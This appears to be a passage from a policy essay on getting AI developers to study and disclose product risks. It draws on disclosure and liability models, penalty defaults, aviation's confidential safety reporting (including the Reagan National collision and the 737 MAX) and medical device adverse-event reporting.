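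If the EPA had missed a deadline, whole industries might have had no legal way to get rid of their waste. It met the deadline for every category. Waste companies might otherwise have tried to delay the standards, but now they needed them, so they had a reason to supply data and not obstruct the EPA.

A deadline does not have this effect if the default suits the people with the information. Some laws treat a permit as granted when the agency fails to answer in time. An applicant who expects that outcome has no reason to volunteer information, and a busy agency may be content to let the deadline pass.

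### How a duty to publish can stop a company looking

If companies must publish what they learn about their products' risks, some will choose not to investigate. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models this choice. Each company sells a product that does an unknown amount of harm, and it can pay to find out how much, at a cost that differs between companies. Buyers know the average harm of all products, but not the harm from a particular one or whether its maker has investigated.

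When publication is voluntary, companies publish good results and hide bad ones. One might expect buyers to see through this. If they assumed the worst about every silent company, the safest of those companies would publish to prove them wrong, then the next safest, until hardly any stayed silent. But some companies are silent because they never looked, and buyers cannot tell them from the ones with something to hide. The harm that buyers expect from a silent company is

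s = q · m + (1 − q) · b

where q is the share of silent companies that never looked, m is the average harm of all products, and b is the average harm of the products whose makers are hiding bad results. Suppose that m is 10, b is 30, and nine in ten silent companies never looked. Buyers then expect a harm of 12, and a company that knows its product does a harm of 30 benefits from being mistaken for an ignorant one.

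When companies must publish their results, they cannot hide bad ones, so they gain less from investigating and fewer do it. Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Buyers learn about bad results as well as good ones when disclosure is mandatory, but companies do more research when it is voluntary.

In a simplified example, a study costs a developer 1. It has an 80% chance of producing good news, which earns the developer 4 if published, and a 20% chance of producing bad news, which loses it 20 if published. Publishing nothing brings no further gain or loss, because buyers cannot tell whether the developer did the study.

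- With voluntary disclosure, studying yields 0.8 × 4 − 1 = 2.2 on average, because the developer keeps bad news to itself.
- With mandatory disclosure, studying yields 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 20 − 1 = −1.8.

| Rule | If it studies | If it does not | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | +2.2 | 0 | Studies, and hides bad news |
| Mandatory disclosure | −1.8 | 0 | Does not study |
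| Mandatory disclosure and a charge of 5 for not studying | −1.8 | −5 | Studies, and publishes the result |

Any charge above 1.8 would make the developer run the study. A charge equal to the cost of the study would be too small, because the developer also fears the result.

The developer in the example has less reason to investigate than the companies in Polinsky and Shavell's model. Those companies can adjust their prices to whatever they learn, so information always has some value to them, and mandatory disclosure discourages only some of them from investigating. The developer would lose so much more from bad news than it would gain from good news that it would refuse even a free study. That could happen if bad news also led to lawsuits or a scandal.

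Both versions assume the developer cannot repair a fault. Suppose it could fix one for 3 before publishing and so avoid the loss of 20. Studying would then yield 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 − 1 = 1.6, and the developer would study even without a charge. A short delay between discovery and publication can therefore encourage research, provided the developer can fix the fault and users do not suffer too much in the meantime.

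### Why the liability rule matters

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a negligence rule gives the same results as no liability. Companies meet the courts' standard of care, so buyers still bear the remaining harm. Information about risk therefore affects sales, and companies have a reason to avoid or hide bad results.

Under strict liability, it makes no difference whether disclosure is voluntary or mandatory. Buyers know that the company will compensate them, so they do not care how risky the product is. The company still has a reason to learn about the risk, since it will have to pay for the harm and can set its price to match.

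Ramakrishnan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that strict liability can make ignorance more attractive. The difference comes from their assumptions about proof. In the model, victims receive full compensation whether or not the company has studied its product. Ramakrishnan considers cases in which victims may be unable to prove what harmed them without evidence that the company controls. If a company has to pay for every harm that someone can trace to it, having evidence of what caused a harm increases its risk of liability.

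Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer choosing how to release a model that criminals could use for cyberattacks. If customers use the model through the developer's servers, the developer can keep logs that may later show an attacker used it. If anyone can download the model, victims will find it harder to prove that an attacker used it. The developer can therefore reduce its liability by choosing the more dangerous release. Under negligence, a court might at least find that choice careless, but under strict liability, carelessness doesn't affect whether the developer has to pay.

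For diffuse harm, Ramakrishnan's assumption is more realistic. In the earlier shopping assistant example, the developer paid for one ten-thousandth of the harm, and strict liability only doubled that. Buyers who cannot expect compensation are in much the same position as buyers with no right to it, so the duty to publish can still discourage companies from investigating.

### Orders, presumptions and charges

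Regulators could order developers to investigate. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be best if the government could also make companies do the right research, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. US rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for flame resistance but not for poisonous smoke.

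Casper and colleagues are more optimistic about orders. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They argue that ignorance can justify delaying a ban, but that it makes duties to assess, document and report more urgent. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence, and found that the EU was the only one of seven jurisdictions that, in February 2025, required developers to monitor their systems after release and report on them. To the objection that such reports could lead to stricter laws, they reply that lawmakers would still have to find the evidence persuasive. That is a fair answer from the public's point of view, but it also confirms that honest reporting can hurt a developer's interests.

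Wagner proposes a penalty default for chemicals. If a manufacturer had not done a minimum set of tests, a claimant would only have to show exposure to the chemical and a serious harm that it might have caused. The court would then presume that the chemical caused the harm unless the manufacturer proved otherwise. A manufacturer that had tested comprehensively and found its product safe would be immune from suit. The ordinary rules would apply to manufacturers whose testing fell between these two levels.

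Ramakrishnan suggests making a developer that loses a case pay extra damages if it did not try to discover and disclose the harm, or did not hire independent experts to look for such harms. Directors who hired no such experts would be personally liable after a catastrophe. But Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully remove the incentive to stay ignorant, and concludes that the law must also require developers to investigate, with independent parties checking that they do.

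A penalty default is most useful when a regulator knows which harm it is worried about but not how to study it. The developer then has to propose a study good enough to escape the default. Three draft rules show how this could work.

1. **A cap on use.** A developer may supply software that screens job applicants, but only for 50,000 applicants a year. The regulator lifts the cap once the developer has filed data showing how the software's selections differ by age, sex and ethnicity.
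2. **A presumption of cause.** If a person harms themselves after heavy use of a chatbot, and the developer has not done a minimum study of that risk, the court presumes that the chatbot contributed. The developer can try to prove that it did not.
3. **A charge for ignorance.** A chatbot developer with more than 10 million users pays 50 cents per user each year for every harm on an official list, such as loneliness, that it has not studied. The regulator spends the money on studying that harm itself and publishes the results.

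The cap is looser than a ban on unstudied products because nobody can collect data on real use until people use the software. The EU's chemicals law, REACH, can require data before sale because laboratories can test a chemical in advance.

The charge has an advantage over the one in the numerical example because, if the regulator will do the study anyway, the developer cannot avoid bad news by refusing to look. The developer loses an average of 0.8 from the news whether or not it does the study, so any charge above 1, the cost of the study, is enough to make it investigate.

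### Sham studies

A developer required to investigate may choose a study that it expects to find nothing. In the numerical example, suppose a worthless study costs 0.1 and reveals nothing, and the developer faces the charge of 5 only if the regulator notices the sham. The developer then does better with an honest study only if the regulator catches more than 34% of shams. With a charge of 20, catching 9% would be enough.

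Small studies can easily miss real harms. If chatbots raise loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations, roughly the effect in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, a simple comparison of two groups of 50 people would miss it about 92% of the time. To detect it four times in five, the study would need about 3,100 people, or fewer if researchers also measured everyone's loneliness beforehand. A developer could therefore satisfy a rule that only requires "a study" by running one that was almost certain to find nothing. The rule should state the smallest effect the study must be able to detect and require developers to register their methods before they see any results.

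Under the cap on hiring software, a developer could skew the trial period in a different way, by choosing the employers with the fairest records. The regulator can prevent this by picking employers at random from the developer's customers. Under the presumption of cause, a court would judge the study years later, which might deter sham studies but would leave honest developers unsure whether they had done enough. Wagner proposes that a panel of scientists define the minimum tests.

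### Small firms

A study costs about as much for a small company as for a large one. For a developer a tenth the size of the one in the numerical example, good news brings in 0.4 and bad news costs 2, but the study still costs 1, so studying yields −1.08. If the charge also shrinks to a tenth, or 0.5, the company will pay it and skip the study. If the charge stays at 5, the company will do the study, but the burden will be much heavier relative to its sales than for the larger developer.

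The cap avoids this problem for companies that screen fewer than 50,000 applicants, and the charge's threshold of 10 million users avoids it for products with fewer users. The drawback is that nobody studies the smaller products. Proposition 65 exempts businesses by number of employees, which would be a mistake in AI because a company with nine employees can have millions of users.

The presumption of cause is the most dangerous of the three for a small developer, because one lost case could bankrupt it. Wagner would let manufacturers share the cost of tests or buy the results from one another, and would give them five to ten years to prepare. Sharing could work in AI when many companies build on the same model, though a study of the model may reveal little about a product that each customer configures differently, as Workday's customers do. Five to ten years would be too long, since developers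 replace their models far more often than that. A rule would also have to specify how much a model can change before it needs a new study.

Large developers have less reason to complain. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to risk assessments, which are among the most demanding measures the paper lists.

### Regulators who cannot judge the data

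Under the US Clean Air Act, each state has to write a plan for meeting national air quality standards, and the EPA imposes its own plan on any state that fails to do so. Most states have written their own plans, but the EPA relies mainly on the states' data to review them, and critics say this lets states submit overly optimistic forecasts. They also say the EPA could not take over from many states at once, which weakens its threat to do so.

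An AI regulator that could not assess hiring data would have the same problem with the cap. If the cap lifted automatically after 90 days without an answer, developers could file poor data and wait. If it stayed until the regulator approved, a staff shortage could keep good software off the market. Officials with this discretion could also demand concessions unrelated to the risk. Karkkainen reports that Californian landowners who negotiated over the habitat of a protected songbird complained of something close to extortion, and accepts that the line between negotiation and extortion is thin. Published numerical criteria for lifting the cap would make the decision quicker and harder to abuse.

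Outside experts can help, but many have ties to the industry. Ramakrishnan observes that former employees of the leading developers founded and largely staff many of the organisations that test AI models, and thinks many of these people probably still hold shares in their former employers. The organisations also depend on the developers for access, which gives them a reason not to offend the developers. Courts applying the presumption of cause would have to draw their expert witnesses from the same small group.

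The charge requires the least from the regulator, which can pay a university to run a trial and does not need to understand the model. Zhao and colleagues did not need a developer's logs for their trial. Researchers could randomly assign people to different chatbots to learn whether one company's is worse than another's.

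## Getting candid reports, as aviation does

Researchers studying a product can only answer the questions they think to ask. People who work with the product every day notice other faults, but they may keep quiet if they made a mistake themselves. Aviation regulators have spent fifty years trying to get such people to report.

Aviation began collecting candid reports after a crash on 1 December 1974. The crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing such warnings to other airlines.

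### Where aviation gets its information

In the United States, an aircraft operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately after an accident or certain serious incidents, such as a failure of the flight controls. The NTSB is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces the safety rules and runs air traffic control. The NTSB works out what caused an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. Federal law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to fight its conclusions.

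Accidents are rare, and most of what goes wrong in the air hurts nobody. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which takes confidential reports of such events from pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else. Many airlines have their own reporting programmes, in which a committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the union reviews each report. Airlines also study recorder data from ordinary flights, which can reveal steep approaches that no pilot reported. A programme called ASIAS pools reports and flight data from many airlines.

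| Source | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accident notification | Investigators hear of every crash | Somebody has usually been hurt already |
| ASRS | Mistakes that only the people involved know about | NASA does not check most reports |
| Airline programmes | The airline can act on a report itself | Other airlines may never hear of it |
| Pooled flight data | Events that nobody noticed or reported | The data show what happened but seldom why |
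| NTSB investigation | An independent account of the causes | The NTSB can only recommend changes |

The European Union makes much of this reporting compulsory. When the European Commission (2012) proposed the current law, it said that countries required people to report different events, and that individuals were afraid to report. Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, lists events that pilots, controllers, mechanics and manufacturers' staff must report within 72 hours. Their employer then has 72 hours to tell the national authority and normally three months to finish analysing any safety risk. People can report anything else voluntarily.

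### From a pilot's form to a safety alert

Suppose a pilot at Los Angeles airport mistakes a closed stretch of pavement for a taxiway in heavy rain, notices in time and stops. The pilot spends about half an hour filling in an ASRS form or the airline's own form, which the airline forwards to NASA. In its 2025 *Supporting Statement*, NASA expected about 126,000 ASRS reports a year, with airlines forwarding 85% of them. A report then goes through these steps.

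1. NASA stamps it with the date and time, and two analysts screen it within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.
2. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA forwards it to the authorities with the pilot's name still attached.
3. Otherwise, an analyst may phone the pilot for more detail, and then removes everything that could identify the pilot or anyone else involved.
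4. NASA returns the strip of the form that carries the pilot's name, which serves as a receipt, and keeps no copy. It later destroys the original report.
5. If the analysts see a hazard, NASA sends an alert to an organisation that could fix it. It also adds selected reports to a public database.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes a 2023 alert about taxiway markings at Los Angeles. The airport replied that the markings met the standards but could be hard to see in bad weather. It promised to enlarge the painted X on the closed pavement and move it closer to the runway.

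NASA could not have forced the airport to do this. Between 1999 and 2006, recipients answered only 24% to 36% of alerts and notices each year, according to ASRS figures. But people trust NASA with their mistakes because it has no enforcement power. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA's explanation that its own enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program".

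NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month, up from about 400 in the early days, and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or one for about every 246 reports. Processing the reports costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 each.

### What the pilot gets in return

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) gives the pilot two protections. The FAA will not ask NASA for the report or use it to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of the mistake in another way, perhaps from a controller, it may still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

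- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot should have noticed it.

A violation does not count as "inadvertent" just because the pilot didn't intend it. In *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982), a case about an airliner that landed at the wrong airport, a federal appeals court compared two ways of spilling a drink. Turning suddenly and knocking over a cup is inadvertent. If a person puts the cup on the edge of a table and it falls, the spill is not inadvertent, because they chose to put it there, even though they didn't want it to fall. The law firm Shackelford describes a later case in which the NTSB, which also hears pilots' appeals, found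 that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, so the waiver did not apply.

### Just culture

People in aviation call the principle behind these protections "just culture". Under the EU regulation, it means people are not punished for actions or decisions that fit their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. A person loses protection for wilful misconduct, or for a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure to take the care that was evidently needed. A mechanic who misreads a diagram and fits the wrong bolt would normally keep this protection, but one who signs for an inspection without doing it would lose it.

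The EU therefore protects some careless people whom the American waiver might not. But its regulation leaves national criminal law in place, so a prosecutor can still bring charges after a fatal accident.

*Just Culture*, a book by the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, argues that who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour matters more than where it is drawn. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies Dekker's work to AI and warns that organisations that fear blame spend money on legal protection when they could have spent it on safety.

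### Did reporting make flying safer?

Convergence Analysis (2024), a research group that wants a similar system for AI, credits ASRS with "drastically reducing the fatality rate in US aviation" around its launch, but gives no evidence. The claim is hard to test because ASRS opened to the whole country at once, leaving no comparison group. Fatal accident rates had fallen steeply in the 1960s, before ASRS existed. After the TWA crash, the FAA addressed that kind of accident directly by requiring large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* credits technology, operating practices, regulation and a professional workforce for the industry's safety.

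Some of those improvements drew on the reports. NASA says ASRS contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight, and helped develop teamwork training for crews. NASA also admits that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". There is much stronger evidence that the reports led to particular repairs, such as the markings at Los Angeles, than that they lowered the death rate.

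We cannot settle the question by counting reports. The number rose by about 62% between 2020 and 2023, from 65,656 to 106,087. NASA called the increase a sign of a "healthy safety culture" (AVweb, *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*), but air travel was also recovering from the pandemic. A fall would have been equally ambiguous, since it could mean that flying was safer or that pilots were more afraid to report. ACSF (2026), a safety foundation that reviews reports from business aviation, concludes that they show where risk is concentrated but not how much it has changed.

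Even a count of confirmed events can mislead if it mixes trivial and serious ones. A runway incursion occurs when an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. In 2025 the United States had slightly fewer runway incursions overall but 44% more of the most serious ones (Ryan, 2026, *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*).

### The warnings before the Reagan National collision

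On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport, just outside Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was flying along Route 4, a charted path beside the Potomac River with a maximum height of 200 feet, but the collision happened at about 278 feet. Even at the 200-foot limit, a helicopter over the river's eastern bank would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet approaching runway 33.

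In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chairwoman Homendy (2026) described how much information about the danger existed before the collision.

| Source | Period | What it showed near the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports about close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes |
| Automatic cockpit instructions to avoid a collision | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month |
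| FAA risk-detection software | October 2021 to December 2024 | About 390 encounters a month within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically |
| Radar data for helicopter Routes 1 and 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet, including 348 within 500 feet |

The software's figure comes to about 15,200 encounters in 39 months. Many probably broke no rule, because pilots there often agreed to keep clear of each other by sight. The 348 encounters within 500 feet are harder to dismiss. They averaged about 67 a year, while airline pilots filed only about 18 reports a year. The two sources define a close call differently, and other reporting systems held more reports, but the comparison suggests that pilots' reports alone would have understated the danger.

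Before the collision, the FAA had not used its radar data to track close encounters. Its software flagged 874 events in the area between June 2022 and May 2025, but reviewers looked mainly for broken rules and classified none of the events as a near mid-air collision. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that they were setting off alarms in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

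Controllers at the airport had understood the problem. After a near collision in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or closing the part of Route 4 beside the airport, and repeated the proposal in later years. Members recalled that senior managers never explained why they had not adopted it. The group also asked the FAA to mark dangerous "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for places on the ground. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to act on such recommendations as part of the probable cause.

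Fear is one reason people don't report safety problems. Some FAA staff told investigators they feared retaliation for raising safety issues, and one safety specialist refused to talk until after retiring. Army pilots, however, said they felt comfortable raising concerns, yet the helicopter's brigade had no hazard reports from its pilots in the year before the collision. Homendy cites research in which pilots gave other reasons for not reporting, including the effort and a belief that nothing would change, which the controllers' experience would support.

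At Reagan National, the FAA got plenty of feedback it could learn from, but little that gave it an incentive to act. It both ran and regulated the airspace, and the NTSB could only make recommendations. The FAA removed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025, after 67 people had died. In November 2026, a National Academies study found that hazardous gaps remained around the airport (Daleo, 2026, *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National*). AIN's *Task Group* (2026) mentions an unresolved conflict over the required heights of helicopter routes.

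### What Boeing knew about the 737 MAX

Boeing had information about the 737 MAX that pilots and regulators needed. It had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Two Boeing pilots later learned that MCAS could act at much lower speeds than the FAA officials responsible for pilot training believed, but did not tell those officials. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that the two had deceived the FAA, though a jury acquitted one of them of fraud. In 2017 Boeing also discovered that a warning about disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the aircraft, but it did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash.

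On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia counteracted the software, switched off the motor that was moving the nose and landed safely. Their written report left out important details, including how they had regained control. The same plane crashed the next day with a different crew, killing 189 people. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Some American pilots complained to ASRS about how little information the manual gave. The model stayed in service until a second plane crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people.

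A confidential reporting system for pilots could not have made up for the information Boeing withheld. The Lion Air crew could describe how the aircraft behaved, but they had never heard of MCAS. Boeing's engineers and test pilots knew about it, and their reports would have had to reach someone outside the company.

### What carries over to AI

Like Boeing's staff, an AI developer's engineers, testers and complaint handlers may see a problem long before the public does, and an independent body could take confidential reports from them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory agency as one of the main design decisions. ASRS is a good reason to use a body with no power to punish.

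The terms would have to be different for AI, though. Pilots report partly because the FAA could otherwise suspend their licences. AI engineers have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement, so a regulator's promise not to punish them would give them little reason to report. Removing names also protects people less in a small industry. Perhaps ten people could have written a report about a particular test of an unreleased model, compared with the thousands of pilots who could have written one about Los Angeles airport.

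*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests that standard AI incident reports should avoid free text and use categories broad enough that each contains many reports. This would hide the writer's identity better, but it would lose much of what makes ASRS useful. The FAA calls its written accounts a rich source of information about hazards and human factors.

Pilots usually know when they have nearly hit something, and they share the danger with their passengers. An AI developer's engineers are rarely present when a user gets bad advice, and the user may not recognise it as bad. Aviation authorities also know how many flights take off, so they can calculate the rate of events per flight. Developers could count conversations, but these can range from one question about a recipe to six hours of advice about a divorce.

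A crash also exposes gaps in the reporting. The collision at Reagan National led investigators to search seven years of radar data and find what the FAA had missed. If a chatbot makes millions of people slightly lonelier, no single event would prompt such a search, and the lack of reports may be mistaken for a lack of harm indefinitely.

Chatzipanagiotis has proposed applying aviation's principles to AI incident reporting in the EU. According to Ansari's summary in *Beyond Training* (2026), the proposal would separate reporting from liability and have independent bodies investigate incidents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* argues that the aviation regulation shows a duty to report can coexist with protection for the reporter. It suggests a similar approach for Article 73 of the AI Act, which requires providers to report serious incidents.

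But the aviation regulation mainly protects individuals, while Article 73 places its duty on companies. A pilot who drifts off course has usually made a mistake, whereas a company that releases a model after weighing its risks has chosen to accept them. If reporting removed all liability for that decision, the company would have less reason to make it carefully. The FAA has a separate programme for airlines and manufacturers, which may avoid a fine if they promptly disclose a violation and fix its cause. Any safe harbour for AI companies could also require them to fix the cause, while employees who report would keep their protection regardless of what the company did.

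Independent investigation would suit AI well if investigators could get the evidence, most of which developers and deployers hold. Legal authority may not be enough to obtain it. Homendy says the FAA repeatedly failed to give the NTSB information it had asked for, even after agreeing to.

For diffuse harm, pooled flight data are a better model than ASRS, because radar records a close encounter even when neither pilot notices it. An AI equivalent would look for signs of harm across many developers' logs, but someone would first have to decide what to count. Even aviation has no standard measure of when two aircraft are too close, and the NTSB has asked the FAA to create one. Deciding when a chatbot has become too large a part of someone's life would be much harder.

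## Finding problems in manufacturers' reports, as medical device regulators do

Boeing knew things about the 737 MAX that no pilot could have reported. Medical device law deals with this problem by requiring manufacturers to report problems themselves. In the United States, a company that learns its pacemaker or insulin pump may have hurt someone must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises devices for sale. The same duty covers AI that reads scans or predicts disease, so there is already some evidence on how well manufacturers' reports reveal problems with AI.

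### Who has to report what

The duties in FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* depend on who learns of the problem and how bad it is.

| Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to | FDA | 30 days |
| Manufacturer | A malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to death or serious injury if it happened again | FDA | 30 days |
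| Manufacturer | An event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has designated | FDA | 5 working days |
| Importer | A death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 days |
| Importer | A malfunction of the same kind | Manufacturer | 30 days |
| Hospital or nursing home | A death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital or nursing home | A serious injury | Manufacturer, or the FDA if nobody knows who made the device | 10 working days |

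The clock starts when the organisation becomes aware of the event. Doctors and patients may report problems themselves but do not have to.

Suppose an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein, stops without sounding its alarm, and a nurse notices in time. The hospital has no duty to report the fault, because nobody was hurt. But if it complains to the manufacturer, the manufacturer must record the complaint and work out whether the same fault could kill or seriously injure another patient. If it could, the manufacturer has 30 days to report it. This duty to report malfunctions brings near misses into the system. A complaint can be any written, electronic or spoken claim that the device is deficient in areas such as quality, safety or performance. A chatbot developer with the same duty might have to assess the warnings that users now type to the chatbot.

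The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*, and has published them in its MAUDE database since 1999. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single platform for all the products it regulates, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which was due to replace MAUDE by the end of May. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) explains that manufacturers' duties stay the same, but outsiders should find it much easier to compare products and spot trends. The law firm advises companies to prepare for more questions from campaigners and plaintiffs' lawyers.

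European Union law gives manufacturers 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if someone has died or suffered an unexpected serious decline in health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. Manufacturers must also file a trend report when minor incidents or expected side effects become significantly more frequent or severe than they had forecast, if the increase could change whether the device's benefits outweigh its risks. If the maker of a glucose monitor expects its sensor to irritate the skin of 2% of users and it irritates 6%, the company may have to report the increase even if nobody has needed treatment.

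This kind of duty can cover diffuse harm because it is triggered by the rate of problems and doesn't require a death or a breakdown. The weakness is that the manufacturer both forecasts the rate and counts the problems, so a high forecast makes a report less likely.

### Finding a signal without a denominator

The MAUDE database does not record how many people use each product, so nobody can turn its counts of reports into rates. Thirty reports of a device's battery failing could come from a thousand users or a million. Regulators can still compare the mix of problems that people report about different products.

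Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed a simple way to find problems in UK reports of drug reactions. The proportional reporting ratio is the share of a product's reports that concern a particular problem, divided by the same share for other products. If 30 of the 1,000 reports on one device concern battery failure, compared with 100 of the 20,000 reports on all other devices, the ratio is 3% divided by 0.5%, or 6.

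| | Battery failure | Other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| This device | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other devices | 100 | 19,900 | 20,000 |

The ratio is (30 / 1,000) / (100 / 20,000) = 3% / 0.5% = 6.

Evans and colleagues treated a result as a signal if there were at least three cases, the ratio was at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic was at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, and a value of 4 or more would come up by chance less than 5% of the time. Here it is about 97, so the result easily meets all three criteria, and somebody should read those 30 reports.

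A ratio of 6 does not mean that the battery is six times as likely to fail. If 2 million people use this device and 4 million use the others, users have reported 1.5 battery failures per 100,000 people for this device and 2.5 for the others. This device may well have the better battery, and its ratio may be high only because its users report few other problems.

Unrelated reports can also hide a real fault. If a bad batch of casings added 9,000 reports about the same device, battery failures would drop from 3% of its reports to 0.3%, and the ratio would fall from 6 to 0.6, even though just as many batteries had failed. The ratio also depends on which devices are used for comparison. Hip implants have no batteries, so almost any battery-powered device would look suspicious next to them. News coverage of a fault can prompt more reports of it and raise the ratio without any change in the product.

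When every product has the same fault, the ratio stays near 1. If all chatbots made people equally lonely and users reported it equally often, no chatbot would stand out.

Evans and colleagues tried the method on the 15 new drugs with the most reports and found 481 signals. Of these, 70% were side effects doctors already knew about, and another 13% probably came from the patient's illness. The remaining 17%, or about 80 signals, needed further study. The calculation therefore produced a manageable number of leads without any data on how widely the drugs were used. The FDA uses related methods on its own databases. But these methods can only detect problems that somebody has reported.

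### Problems that hospitals keep to themselves

GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986) found that about 99% of the problems community hospitals had with ten types of device in 1984 never reached the FDA. GAO, which investigates government programmes for the US Congress, had surveyed a representative sample of the hospitals. About 9% of the problems had injured someone, and 37% could have led to serious injury or death. Hospitals had told nobody outside about roughly half of the problems, and they were no more likely to report a problem when it had hurt a patient. They were more likely to report one if the device was under warranty or if the manufacturer was at fault rather than their own staff.

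The survey covers the period before manufacturers had to report, so the figure may be much lower today. GAO expected the new duty to help only slightly, because manufacturers could not report what hospitals never told them. Congress strengthened the law in 1990, and manufacturers' reports almost quadrupled between the late 1980s and the early 1990s. But according to GAO's *Medical Device Reporting*, the FDA did not follow up on them systematically, so the system still gave no early warning.

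Reporting rises when a regulator recruits the people who see the problems. The FDA received 0.045 reports per hospital before it set up MedSun, a network of hospitals and other facilities that take part in reporting. Within the network, the average is about 7.5 per hospital per year, according to GAO. Hospitals that join are probably keener to report than most, but that can hardly explain a more than 150-fold difference. Outside such networks, reporting still seems to be uncommon. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pools surveys of health professionals and finds that about 45% had come across harm or problems linked to a device, while about 17% had ever reported one. The surveys varied widely, so these are rough averages.

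Power morcellators cut up tissue inside the body so that a surgeon can remove it through a small incision, but if the tissue contains an undetected cancer, they can spread it. According to The Cancer Letter's *Marcia Crosse*, the FDA had known since 1991 that morcellators could spread tissue, yet it received no reports of harm until December 2013. FDA inspectors later visited 17 hospitals and found that the vast majority did not report deaths and injuries from devices on time. The surgeon would have seen nothing go wrong, because the device cut up the tissue as intended. If a cancer spread, a different doctor might find it months later.

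### Late reports

Manufacturers sometimes know about a problem but do not report it on time. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examines 4.4 million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, it compares the date the manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date the report arrived.

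| Time taken | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because the date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

A study of manufacturers' reports on medical devices found that about 600,000 were late, including 1,004 about deaths. BMJ Group's announcement of the study, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, puts the number at over 1.2 million, but more than half of those reports have no usable date. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% were late for the riskiest class of device, compared with 6.9% for the safest. The researchers could not tell whether the delays had harmed anyone.

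Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, which suggests that most companies can meet the deadline. BD, one of the companies with the most late reports, told MedTech Dive that its late reports came from a review of 2 million service records dating from 2018, which it carried out after an inspection in March 2020. If so, a company that searches its old records looks worse in these figures than one that never searches, so any penalty for lateness should be lighter for events that a company finds through its own review.

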